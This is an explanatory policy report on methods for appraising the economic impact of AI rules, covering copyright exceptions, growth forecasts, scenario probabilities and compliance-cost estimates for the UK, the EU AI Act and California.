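According to the UK government, the creative industries attracted 10% of Britain's foreign direct investment between 2010 and 2023, but software and IT accounted for over 70% of the projects. Businesses invested £57 billion in software and databases in 2023, compared with £7 billion in artistic originals such as films, books and recordings. Copyright protects both, but a software company that wants to train models on other people's text may have different interests from a novelist.

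Double counting can also happen along a supply chain. Say a law firm pays £100 for an AI tool that saves it £300 of staff time. The law firm is £200 better off, and the AI company gains £100 minus its costs. Adding the £300 saving to the £100 of AI revenue counts the fee twice. An assessment risks this error whenever it adds growth in the AI sector to gains from adoption. The safest approach is to follow each sale from seller to buyer and record each party's gain once.

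### Whose gains count

British appraisals count gains to UK residents, so an analyst should leave out profits that go to shareholders abroad. Firms with headquarters abroad earned 52% of the British AI sector's revenue in 2024, but that figure is not the share of benefits that leaves the country. These firms pay British staff and taxes, and their British customers keep their own consumer surplus.

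Some creative businesses have foreign owners too. When officials counted AI licensing deals with British content companies, they included the *Financial Times*, which belongs to the Japanese group Nikkei. A fee paid to the newspaper comes into Britain, but part of the resulting profit may go abroad.

Some of the money from foreign developers' fees would probably be a net gain for Britain, but Peukert expects users to bear most of the cost of royalties through higher prices. If an American developer paid British publishers £100 million and recovered £60 million of it from British subscribers, Britain would be £40 million better off before administrative costs. The effect on prices is probably small for now. The UK government estimates that the world market for AI training data is about 1% of global investment in AI, though wider licensing would raise that share.

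### Does adoption make developer rules unimportant?

Rules on AI affect developers, the firms and people who use AI, and incumbents such as publishers and film studios. Incumbents can belong to more than one of these groups. In December 2025, 43% of creative businesses used AI, compared with 25% of all businesses, although the share was 56% in software and only 12% in music, performing and visual arts. If an advertising agency would lose £20,000 in licence fees under a copyright exception but save £50,000 with better tools, the assessment should record a net gain of £30,000.

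Most of the expected gains come from adoption, though rules on developers can still matter. An exception that changes only where companies train their models would probably have little effect on those gains. About 44% of British firms that use AI buy ready-made external software, often built on foreign models.

CCIA accepts much of this reasoning. In an earlier briefing, *AI and Copyright: Impact Assessment Approach* (2025), it asks officials to judge costs and benefits under the same scenario. If a British copyright exception only moves training from California to Britain, it should have little effect on licensing, because developers could already use the works in California. But in that scenario, supporters cannot count the whole £55–140 billion from adoption as a benefit of the exception, since Britain would get most of it anyway.

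The News Media Association objects that developers already pay for content and that an exception would undermine this market. Sinclair answers that every deal the association's consultants cite involves at least one American company, and that American developers sign licences even though they can rely on fair use. This is decent evidence that licences and permissive law can coexist, but weaker evidence of what would happen in Britain. The scope of fair use is still in dispute, so some developers may be paying to avoid losing in court, and a clear exception would remove that motive.

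Developer rules matter more to firms that build or adapt their own tools. Around 22% of firms using AI have systems developed in-house, and the smaller of these firms may be unable to move training abroad. In Public First's survey for Microsoft, 39% of firms already mining data named legal risk as a barrier to using more AI, though it is unclear how much of that risk came from copyright.

The argument fails altogether when a rule decides which products people can buy. If compulsory licensing drove leading developers out of Britain, businesses that use their models without training any of their own would lose those tools, and start-ups would lose the products they had built on them. A safety test that delayed a model's release would also affect every customer, who would go without whatever the new model adds to the one they already have. So an analyst has to work out whether a rule changes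 where developers work, what they can sell, or both, before estimating how much of the adoption gain is at stake.

### How large would the changes have to be?

Suppose an exception costs the incumbents 0.5% of £146 billion, or £0.73 billion a year. To match this, it would have to raise the gains from adoption by £0.73 billion, which is about 0.5% of £140 billion or 1.3% of £55 billion. Other losses work the same way:

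| Loss to creative industries | Loss in GVA | Rise needed if adoption is worth £140 billion | Rise needed if adoption is worth £55 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £0.15 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | £0.73 billion | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 2% | £2.92 billion | 2.1% | 5.3% |

This calculation uses GVA only for illustration. The creative figure is for 2024, while the adoption figures are for 2030. None of these figures measures surplus or allows for people finding other work, and the creative total still includes software. Excluding software would reduce the 0.5% loss to £0.42 billion and the required rise to between 0.3% and 0.8%.

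A 0.5% loss would be £0.73 billion, a third of the current world market for AI training data, so British creators could hardly lose that much in licence fees today. They could lose that much if licensing would otherwise have grown a great deal, or if the exception discouraged a lot of new work.

The effect on adoption is even harder to estimate. Only about 1% of businesses say copyright risk is holding back their use of AI. A quarter of businesses use AI, so if that 1% joined them, the number of users would rise by about 4%, well above the required rise. But some of these firms may already use AI, others may have only minor uses in mind, and an exception for training might not remove the risk that worries them, so the true effect could easily be close to zero.

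Public First's *Why text and data mining matters for Britain’s businesses, our economy* goes to the other extreme. It combines a survey of 1,000 firms with a model of how four copyright policies would affect AI adoption. Sinclair reports that it found AI's contribution to GDP would be 43% lower without an exception. If that held for the whole £55–140 billion, the gain from an exception would be more than 30 times the 0.5% loss. A result that large needs a convincing account of which tools firms would lack, since most popular ones come from abroad.

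For the creative percentage, the most useful evidence would be licence terms, which a public body could collect in confidence. Analysts need to know how much British copyright owners earn from works that developers could otherwise copy freely online, and how much new work this income pays for. They could also compare creative output in Japan and Singapore, before and after those countries introduced their exceptions, with output in similar countries that introduced none. CCIA cites the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz, who sees no substantive evidence of a decline in Japan, but Japan's creative industries might have grown faster without the exception.

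To estimate the adoption percentage, the UK government plans to survey businesses on how far copyright affects their use of AI. Because asking whether copyright is a barrier will not produce a usable number, the government would have to ask firms which projects they dropped, delayed or moved abroad because of copyright, what those projects would have earned, and what the firms used instead.

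## Putting a value on benefits that have not yet arrived

Even a good estimate of how much a rule changes AI adoption can't be turned into an economic impact without knowing what adoption is worth, and nobody can yet observe its value in 2030. Analysts estimate that value by comparing AI with earlier technologies, adding up the tasks AI could make cheaper, asking users how much they would have to be paid to go without it, or looking at revenue and share prices. These methods measure different things, and even two economists using the same method can reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

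### Comparison with earlier technologies

The British range of £20–90 billion for the AI sector in 2030 takes one line of arithmetic. Officials started with the sector's GVA in 2024, £11.8 billion before rounding, and let it grow at a constant rate g for six years:

GVA in 2030 = £11.8 billion × (1 + g)^6

At 10% a year this gives £21 billion, and at 40% it gives £89 billion. The rates come from earlier technologies, and a UK government footnote gives 8% for railways and 40% for mobile telecoms. The range is wide because AI could turn out more like railways or more like mobile phones, and the assessment gives no reason to expect either.

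Recent data don't help much. According to the same footnote, the sector grew by 79% a year between 2022 and 2024. Six more years at that pace would take it to about £390 billion, roughly 15% of today's British economy. Few people would forecast this, because young industries usually slow down, but a forecaster still has to assume when the slowdown will start and how sharp it will be.

Railways and mobile phones are also successful technologies. A fairer comparison would include some that disappointed, such as supersonic airliners. It would also compare each technology with AI at the same age, since an industry rarely grows as fast in its fifth decade as in its first.

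Comparisons can also make a technology look too small. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet's economic impact would be no greater than the fax machine's. America was already in a productivity boom driven by information technology. Historical comparison works best as a check on other methods. For example, a forecast that AI will spread faster than any previous technology might be right, but it needs an explanation.

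### Adding up tasks

Most economists prefer to build the estimate from the work people do. They ask what share of tasks AI could affect, how many of those are worth handing over, and how much money this saves:

productivity gain = exposed share of tasks × share worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of output

The result is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs that Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used in two well-known 2024 papers. It adds three scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute.

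| Forecast | Exposed tasks | Worth automating | Cost saving | Labour's share | Gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% in six years |
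| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

(Korinek and colleagues work with logarithms of cost, converted here to percentages, so multiplying across their rows gives lower figures than theirs, by about a quarter in the extreme scenario.)

Aghion and Bunel's forecast is ten times Acemoglu's, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three. The differences in exposure, profitability and savings are moderate, but they multiply together. Many sensitivity tests vary only one input at a time, which makes the forecast look much more certain than it is.

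GDP can rise by more than total factor productivity because higher productivity attracts investment. In Korinek and colleagues' model, GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) is near the bottom of that range, with a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

The formula has several weaknesses. Its inputs go out of date. Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure, for example, rests on estimates of what GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do. Exposure also doesn't fully predict use. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American workers, found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in adoption between tasks. In most occupations where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers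 use it. Finally, the formula covers only existing paid work, so it misses what people do with AI at home and products that don't exist yet.

### Why some models predict explosive growth

The OECD, whose work is behind Britain's £55–140 billion for adoption, comes out between Acemoglu and the most optimistic forecasters. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, review all three camps. Here they are side by side:

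| Forecast | Effect of AI | Work that AI cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP growth rises by about 0.07 percentage points a year | Nearly all of it stays with people |
| OECD | Labour productivity growth rises by 0.4–1.3 points a year | Sectors that use little AI hold back the total |
| Explosive-growth models | Growth far above anything in recent history | Almost none is left, in production or in research |

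The crucial assumption is whether people remain necessary for some important part of production and research. Suppose building a house takes 100 days, and AI and robots eliminate 60 of them. Builders can then put up houses two and a half times as fast, but further progress on the automated work adds nothing, because the other 40 days still need people. If machines can do that work too, output can grow as fast as the supply of machines. If machines can also do research, each generation can design a better one, and growth may keep accelerating.

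According to Karger and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about half if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Korinek and colleagues leave out most of the research feedback even in their extreme scenario. They assume that physical tasks continue to hold research back, so faster discovery adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030. They think this is probably an underestimate.

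Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that textbook growth theory allows an explosion. They argue that it would require five things to hold together:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines make, rather than on scarce land or human company.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
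- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research well enough for technology itself to grow explosively.

They think 4–5% growth a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and they have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They also suggest forecasting how rich a country will be, then calculating the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, while one that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Anyone who assumes double-digit growth in an impact assessment should also be willing to defend the totals it implies.

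### Goods that do not exist yet

Growth models mostly measure how much output rises when production gets cheaper. But much of a new technology's value comes from products that were not for sale before, and if a rule stops such a product from appearing, people may not notice.

Paul Romer's *New Goods, Old Theory, and the Welfare Costs of Trade Restrictions* (1994) shows how large the loss can be when a policy keeps new goods off the market. In a standard model, where the list of goods never changes, a tariff costs a country a share of its income roughly equal to the square of the tariff rate, so a 10% tariff costs about 1%. Romer added a fixed cost of bringing each good to market. A tariff then stops sellers from introducing goods that would barely have covered this cost, and buyers lose the whole surplus from them. The loss can be as much as twice the tariff rate, or 20% of income for the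 same 10% tariff.

The same argument applies to AI rules. For example, a developer might expect to spend £10 million adapting a model for dentists and earn £10.5 million from it, while dentists and patients would gain another £30 million. A rule that adds £1 million to the cost would make the product unprofitable, so the developer would not build it and the country would lose £30.5 million. An assessment that counted only spending on compliance would record no cost, because there would be no product to spend it on. But Romer's result is theoretical, and it depends on how much the missing goods differ from those people can still buy. If a similar dental tool is already on sale, the loss could be very small.

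Jerry Hausman put numbers on a real case in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997). American regulators spent years deciding how to license mobile phones, and commercial service began only in 1983. Hausman used later sales and prices to estimate demand, and worked out what consumers would have gained from earlier service. He put their loss in the tens of billions of dollars. (How to price delay under an AI rule belongs with the rule's costs.)

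His approach relies on the price at which nobody would buy the product. Everything between that price and the actual one is surplus for somebody. If demand follows a straight line, the calculation is short:

consumer surplus = annual revenue ÷ (2 × e)

Here e is the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1%. For a service with revenue of £10 billion a year and an e of 0.5, the surplus is £10 billion a year. If customers are more sensitive to price and e is 2, the surplus is £2.5 billion. The method has to extend the demand curve to prices that nobody has charged, and it needs sales data, which do not exist before a product arrives.

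Surveys can estimate value without sales data. In the March 2026 survey by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, each respondent was asked whether they would give up generative AI for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each sum forms a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value, $124.50 a month. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year.

The calculation stops at $500 a month, but 12% of respondents refused even that. If those people wanted $1,000, the average would rise by about $60 and the national total by almost half. Nearly half of the respondents use AI for work. A freelance designer, for example, may value a chatbot because it lets her take on more clients, but a productivity forecast already includes that gain. Adding the $172 billion to a GDP forecast would count the gain twice.

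Survey results also go out of date quickly. In a small survey in December 2024, the median user wanted only about 50 cents to give up AI for a month. By March 2026 the median was $11.40, presumably in large part because the tools had improved. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab then found that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July, and that growth in the total value came from new users. Neither trend helps much in estimating the value of a model due in 2029, because respondents cannot value something they have never used.

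### Revenue, investment and share prices

Revenue reflects real spending, but it leaves out most of what users gain from AI. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that about 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. By then, more than half of working-age adults were using generative AI. Subscribers switch easily between providers, and the researchers expect competition to leave consumers with a large share of the surplus. AI could therefore become much more useful while revenue per user falls.

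Dividing AI revenue by 3% would not give a meaningful correction for this. The figure comes from William Nordhaus, who found that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the late twentieth century. It is an average across the economy and measures returns after costs, whereas revenue is counted before costs. It also can't show what share AI companies will keep, or whether their current spending will produce any return.

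Higher investment does not necessarily mean greater benefits. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects American investment of $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032. At 3.6% of GDP a year, that would be a larger share of the economy than the railway, electrification or telecoms booms. If the price of chips halved, developers could build the same data centres for far less, and the country would be better off even though investment would be lower.

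Investment shows that investors expect a return. Analysts can work backwards from the spending to the growth that would justify it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) reports that a $1 trillion investment by the largest technology companies may require productivity to nearly triple. Working backwards is a good way to find out what investors would have to believe, but they could be wrong, as many railway investors were.

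Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, discounted to the present. Furman (2026) calculates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American listed firms since ChatGPT's launch. Some of that rise may reflect new value, but some may reflect profits that investors expect these companies to take from competitors, which are a transfer. A rule that made it easier for customers to change AI provider could lower share prices while raising welfare. A fall in share prices after a government announces a rule is therefore evidence about shareholders' losses, and only indirectly about the country's.

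### The evidence in late 2026

So far, AI's measurable effect on the economy comes mostly from building it rather than using it. Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data centre boom has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the stock market boom that accompanied it. The effect is small because around three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. An assessment shouldn't count this 0.6% as a benefit of AI, since the spending would raise demand in the same way if the finished data centres were never used. Furman also sees signs that AI is raising productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large".

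In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find that the recent improvement in American productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. Adoption is growing quickly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In Britain, the share of firms using it rose from 16% to 25% in the year to January 2026, according to the UK government.

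This is weak evidence against large gains later. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios barely differ before 2027, so data from 2026 is little help in predicting which one will occur.

Capabilities have moved much faster. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists and other forecasters about three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. By December 2026, leading models often finished software tasks of a day or more, so in this field AI has come close to the slow scenario about three years early. Economists had given that scenario a probability of nearly 40%. (The comparison is rough. The scenarios also cover robotics and other fields, and count an ability only once AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.)

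Faster progress in AI capabilities has not settled the disagreement about AI's economic value. Moll and Imas write that the capabilities explosion is already happening, citing OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, but they still expect single-digit growth. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the economy in 2050 mainly because they expect different economic effects from very capable AI, and less because they expect different rates of progress. An analyst who updates an assessment after every impressive model release could therefore be revising the assumption about AI progress when the assumption about its economic effects matters more.

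### Building scenarios with probabilities

No method gives a reliable single figure, which is another reason to assess a rule separately in several possible futures. *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (Government Actuary's Department, 2026) recommends scenario analysis and stress tests over a single "best estimate" for transformational policies. But if scenarios have no probabilities, readers can choose the one that suits them. An assessment should therefore state probabilities, even rough ones, and show how much the results depend on them.

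Korinek and colleagues' scenarios are a good starting point because each specifies what AI does. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts American GDP in January 2030 at $33.56 trillion without AI, and at $34.10 trillion, $36.34 trillion and $44.44 trillion in the three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the analyst has to supply them.

Surveys can help analysts estimate the probability of a scenario, but they are easy to misuse. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the study by Karger and colleagues, reports that economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance. If rapid progress came, the median economist expected growth of only about 3.5% a year, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for 2050. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% by 2030. The probability of that scenario is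 the chance of rapid progress multiplied by the chance that such progress transforms the economy that quickly, so it would be a mistake to use the 14% alone.

An analyst can also estimate the probability from Moll and Imas's list of five conditions. If each condition has a 50% chance, given that the ones before it hold, the chance of all five is about 3%. Multiplying this way can give too low a figure, because a world that meets the first four conditions may be very likely to meet the fifth. At 70% each, the chance of all five is about 17%. But the exercise forces the analyst to say which condition is likely to fail.

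With 3% for the extreme scenario and, purely for illustration, 30% for the substantial one, the sum looks like this:

| Scenario | Gain in GDP in 2030 | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $0.54 trillion | 67% | $0.36 trillion |
| Substantial | $2.78 trillion | 30% | $0.83 trillion |
| Extreme | $10.88 trillion | 3% | $0.33 trillion |
| Expected gain | | | $1.52 trillion |

About a fifth of the expected gain comes from the extreme scenario. Raising its probability to 14%, and lowering the modest scenario's by the same amount, would increase the total to $2.66 trillion, with more than half coming from the extreme scenario. Assessments should always include the last column, because it shows how much of the result depends on the least certain probability.

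The analyst then estimates the rule's effect in each scenario. Suppose it reduces the gain from AI by 1% in all three and brings other benefits worth $20 billion a year. The rule costs about $15 billion at 3%, which is less than those benefits, but $27 billion at 14%, which is more. The switching value, where costs equal benefits, is about 8%, and a minister can at least ask whether the evidence supports a chance above or below that.

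The 1% figure is worth checking before anyone argues about the 8%. In the extreme scenario, a 1% loss is $109 billion a year, an extraordinary cost for something like a testing requirement. If the rule costs a fixed $10 billion in laboratory fees and staff time, the chance of enormous gains does not change that cost. But if it keeps the leading models off the market, the loss could easily exceed 1%. A very large possible benefit should influence the decision only to the extent that the analyst can explain how the rule would reduce it.

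An extra dollar is also worth less in a richer country. The British discount-rate review used a multiplier of 1.25 for how quickly the value of extra money falls. If consumption rose by 32% along with GDP, an extra dollar would be worth about 30% less than in a world without AI, and the $109 billion would count as roughly $77 billion. An analyst who uses a separate discount rate for each scenario has already made this adjustment and should not make it again. GDP is a stand-in for surplus here, and a full assessment would use surplus wherever there is enough evidence.

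Someone can always propose a larger gain. A one-in-a-thousand chance that GDP in 2030 is ten times as large would add another $0.3 trillion, about as much as the extreme scenario. Some unlikely technologies do transform economies, so rejecting every such scenario would discard useful information, but accepting them all would let whoever proposes the largest number determine the decision. A reasonable compromise is to include a scenario if its supporters can explain how it would come about by the date in question and where its probability comes from, and to publish the result with and without it. Catastrophic losses need the same test, though they raise some additional complications.

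The assessment should also specify what evidence would change the probabilities. Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply that people used AI for about 1.4% of work in mid-2026. By 2030 this share reaches 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. A government that measured this share and the savings per task every year would have better evidence for revising its estimates than model releases and share prices.

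## Estimating what the rule will cost

The losses from a rule can be far larger than what companies spend to comply with it. If a law delays a medical AI tool by six months, patients lose six months of its benefits, even if one lawyer finished the paperwork in a week. Official assessments usually include the lawyer's time but not the patients' loss.

### Four kinds of cost

Compliance costs come from the work companies do because of a rule, such as testing systems and writing documents. Delay costs are the surplus that buyers and sellers lose while a product is held back. A rule can also discourage people from starting a firm or building a product at all, and governments have to pay for enforcement.

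The table shows which of these costs analysts counted in three official assessments. The assessments are the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), the study behind the EU's AI Act (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*), and California's assessment of a package that included rules on automated decisions (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*).

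| Cost | How to estimate it | Britain | EU study | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Hours × hourly cost × number of firms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delay | Surplus lost each month × months of waiting | No | No | No |
| Missing firms and products | Model which firms would leave, or estimate demand for the missing product | Only the profits of banned firms | No | Only through a model of total investment |
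| Enforcement | Regulators' staff × cost per person, plus court costs | Regulators' running costs | No | The agency's own costs |

Analysts can ask companies about their compliance costs, but there are no records of products that were never built. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the loss of such products is the long-run cost of regulating AI. Romer's model supports this in theory, but the argument is easy to exaggerate.

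### Britain's estimate

British officials compared three options in 2023. Existing regulators could follow a set of AI principles voluntarily, or they could have a legal duty to consider the principles, with help from a central team. Officials preferred this second option. The third was to copy the draft EU AI Act and create a new regulator. Here are their estimates over ten years, in millions of pounds at present value:

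| | Voluntary principles | Duty on regulators | EU-style law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rules | 2.7 | 5.2 | 33.7 |
| Compliance | 107.4 | 201.9 | 6,664.0 |
| Lost profit from banned systems | 48.4 | 48.4 | 483.7 |
| Regulators' costs | 45.0 | 131.6 | 385.3 |
| Gain from customers' trust | 35.9 | 35.9 | 56.7 |
| Net result | −167.6 | −351.1 | −7,510.1 |

For the EU-style law, officials adapted cost estimates from the EU study. They assumed compliance would cost £36,981 for a high-risk system and £3,305 for a lower-risk one that deals directly with people. They put 8.1% of businesses in the first group and 39% in the second, which makes the average about £4,300 per system. They then multiplied that average by the number of systems and firms.

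In officials' example for 2023, the cost comes to £562 million, of which £513 million falls on businesses that use AI but don't sell it. Officials assumed that 40% of these businesses built AI in-house and would have to comply. In more recent government figures, around 22% of AI-using firms have in-house systems. The surveys may not be comparable, but using 22% would cut the £513 million to about £280 million.

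The estimate for the preferred option depends even more on judgement, because that option would place no new legal duties on businesses. Officials assumed that 80% of AI companies and 10% of other businesses that use AI would change something anyway, at a tenth of the EU cost per system. If these businesses spent a fifth of the EU cost instead, the net cost would rise from £351 million to £553 million. Officials were open about relying on judgement and asked for better evidence in a public consultation.

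Officials expected the preferred option to reduce the harm from AI but put no monetary value on the reduction, so the negative total doesn't mean that the option would do more harm than good. To break even, the option would have to prevent harm worth about £41 million a year.

### How firms respond to the cost

The government also commissioned a model of how companies respond to compliance costs, described in Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023). A small company with two high-risk products, for example, would pay £67,812 under an EU-style law. In the model, it passes half of this on to customers, leaving £33,906. The model assumes every company earns a profit of 10% of its revenue, so one with revenue below about £339,000 could not cover the remaining cost and would close, or never open. Companies that survive spend less on research, which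 reduces their later revenue.

Investors also become more cautious. The consultants assumed that an EU-style law would raise a newspaper-based index of policy uncertainty by 0.19 points, as much as it rose when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. In a Spanish study, each extra point on the index cut small firms' investment rate by 4.7 percentage points. The rate would therefore fall by about 0.9 percentage points, from 13–16%, for two years.

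Product bans caused the largest revenue loss in the model, although they affected only about 3% of AI companies. The consultants assumed that companies with banned products had average revenues, whereas the companies that could not afford to comply were the smallest. If bans fell mainly on start-ups, the loss would be much smaller.

The consultants also modelled a lighter system run by existing regulators. Total compliance costs were higher than under the EU-style law because every AI company had some basic duties. But the industry lost less revenue, since fewer companies faced bans or the expensive high-risk requirements. A comparison based only on compliance costs would therefore have favoured the EU-style law, despite its greater harm to the industry.

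The model is useful for identifying where costs might come from, but it estimates their size poorly. The consultants had to assume the profit margin, the share of costs passed on to customers and the share of companies banned. They interviewed seven AI businesses, held a workshop with seven, and spoke to two AI experts and one regulator. They also measured the results in revenue rather than surplus.

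### The argument over the EU AI Act

Renda and colleagues estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would add about 17% to the cost of a high-risk system if its developer had not already done any of the work. They assumed that high-risk systems would account for 10% of AI investment, which would make the average cost across all AI 1.7% of investment. If the high-risk share were 30%, the average would be 5.1%. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, asked for a review of the assessment and quoted the researchers' admission that the true share was unknown. Renda and colleagues also warned that one-off costs might deter new companies from developing high-risk systems, but their cost estimate covered only compliance.

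The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated a much higher cost of €10.9 billion a year by 2025. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the estimate, by Ben Mueller, included the cost of a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for checking products. European Commission staff had left out this cost because they thought most AI companies already had such a system.

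According to Tech Monitor, the study estimated that setting up such a system and getting one product through its assessment would cost €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year. The top of that range plus one year's upkeep is about €400,000, the figure critics used for a small business. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the study, objected that the estimate was for an entirely new system.

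The two sides largely agreed on the price of a quality system but disagreed about how many companies would have one without the rule. Suppose 1,000 companies sell high-risk AI and a new quality system costs €260,000. If 10% of them lack one, the rule costs €26 million, but if 60% lack one, it costs €156 million. A survey of a few hundred companies would have done more to settle the argument than another estimate of the price.

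In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package to simplify EU digital laws, which included delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties. It estimated that the package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure also covers changes to privacy, data and cybersecurity rules, so it doesn't measure the cost of the AI Act alone. It also leaves out any protection that people would lose.

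### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy agency put several rules in one package, including cybersecurity audits, assessments of privacy risks, and rights for people who face automated decisions about things like jobs and loans. For the rules on automated decisions, Behnke and colleagues assumed that a software developer would spend four to six hours a day on compliance for 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, each business would pay between $21,874 and $32,810.

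They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law used such software, so they tried 25%, 50% and 100% and averaged the results. This gave a cost of $835 million in the first year and $125–250 million a year after that. But averaging treats the three shares as equally likely, which nobody had shown. With the middle estimate of hours, the first-year cost would be about $360 million at 25% and $1.4 billion at 100%, and that range is more informative than the average.

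The package would cost $3.5 billion in its first year. When the economists put this cost into a model of the state's economy, investment fell by $31 billion, or about nine dollars for every dollar of compliance costs. They explain that investment responds strongly to changes in profit. Still, this is a large response to a cost that falls mostly in one year, and they should have compared it with what companies did after earlier privacy laws.

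Business groups thought the estimate of direct costs was too low. CMC (2024), in an analysis published by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), pointed out that the estimate included only wages and payments to contractors, and left out how consumers and businesses would react. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) complained that the economists had not assessed the effect on innovation, though they did address it in less than a page.

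The agency then narrowed the rules. The final version covers software that makes significant decisions with little or no human involvement. It no longer treats targeted advertising or the training of such software as automated decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the changes to the package cut its estimated ten-year cost from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion.

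The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* compares this $4.8 billion with $282 billion in benefits. The quantified benefit is a reduction in cybercrime, which it estimates will be worth $1 billion in 2028 and $111 billion in 2037. But Californians reported losing about $2.2 billion to cybercrime in 2023, according to FBI figures cited by Behnke and colleagues. Many victims never report a crime, and losses are growing, but the 2037 benefit is about 50 times the losses reported in 2023 and needs a much better explanation.

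The economists had put no monetary value on the benefits of the automated-decision rules. The package's ratio of almost 60 to 1 therefore provides no evidence that those rules are worth their cost. An agency that bundles several rules together should publish separate costs and benefits for each one. (The statement also lists a "less stringent" alternative that costs $7.8 billion, more than the rule itself. The agency probably calculated this before narrowing the rule and never updated it.)

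### Asking language models to estimate the hours

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, tried another way of estimating compliance hours. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer and say how long the work would take. These are their answers for the first year:

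| Rule | Official hours | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reporting by frontier developers | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

Rinehart concludes that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than officials did. That is true of Claude and Grok, but ChatGPT's first-year figures are sometimes lower than the official ones. For California, all three models gave higher estimates of the work required in later years than officials had assumed.

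More basically, the official estimate and the models' estimates may not cover the same work. Behnke and colleagues' 120 hours covers only the extra work that the new rule requires, because existing law already makes companies collect much of the information. They say that a complete risk assessment usually takes months. A model told to act as a compliance officer could easily estimate the whole job, and its higher number would then not be evidence that the official one is too low. Rinehart also did not check the models against a rule whose real cost is known.

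His dollar totals also appear to be ten times too high. Using the official figures and a 2% discount rate, he puts the ten-year cost of California's risk assessments at $4–7 billion. Those figures are $207 million in the first year and $31–62 million in each later year, which add up to $0.5–0.7 billion. For automated decisions he gets $18–28 billion, but the same calculation gives $1.9–2.9 billion.

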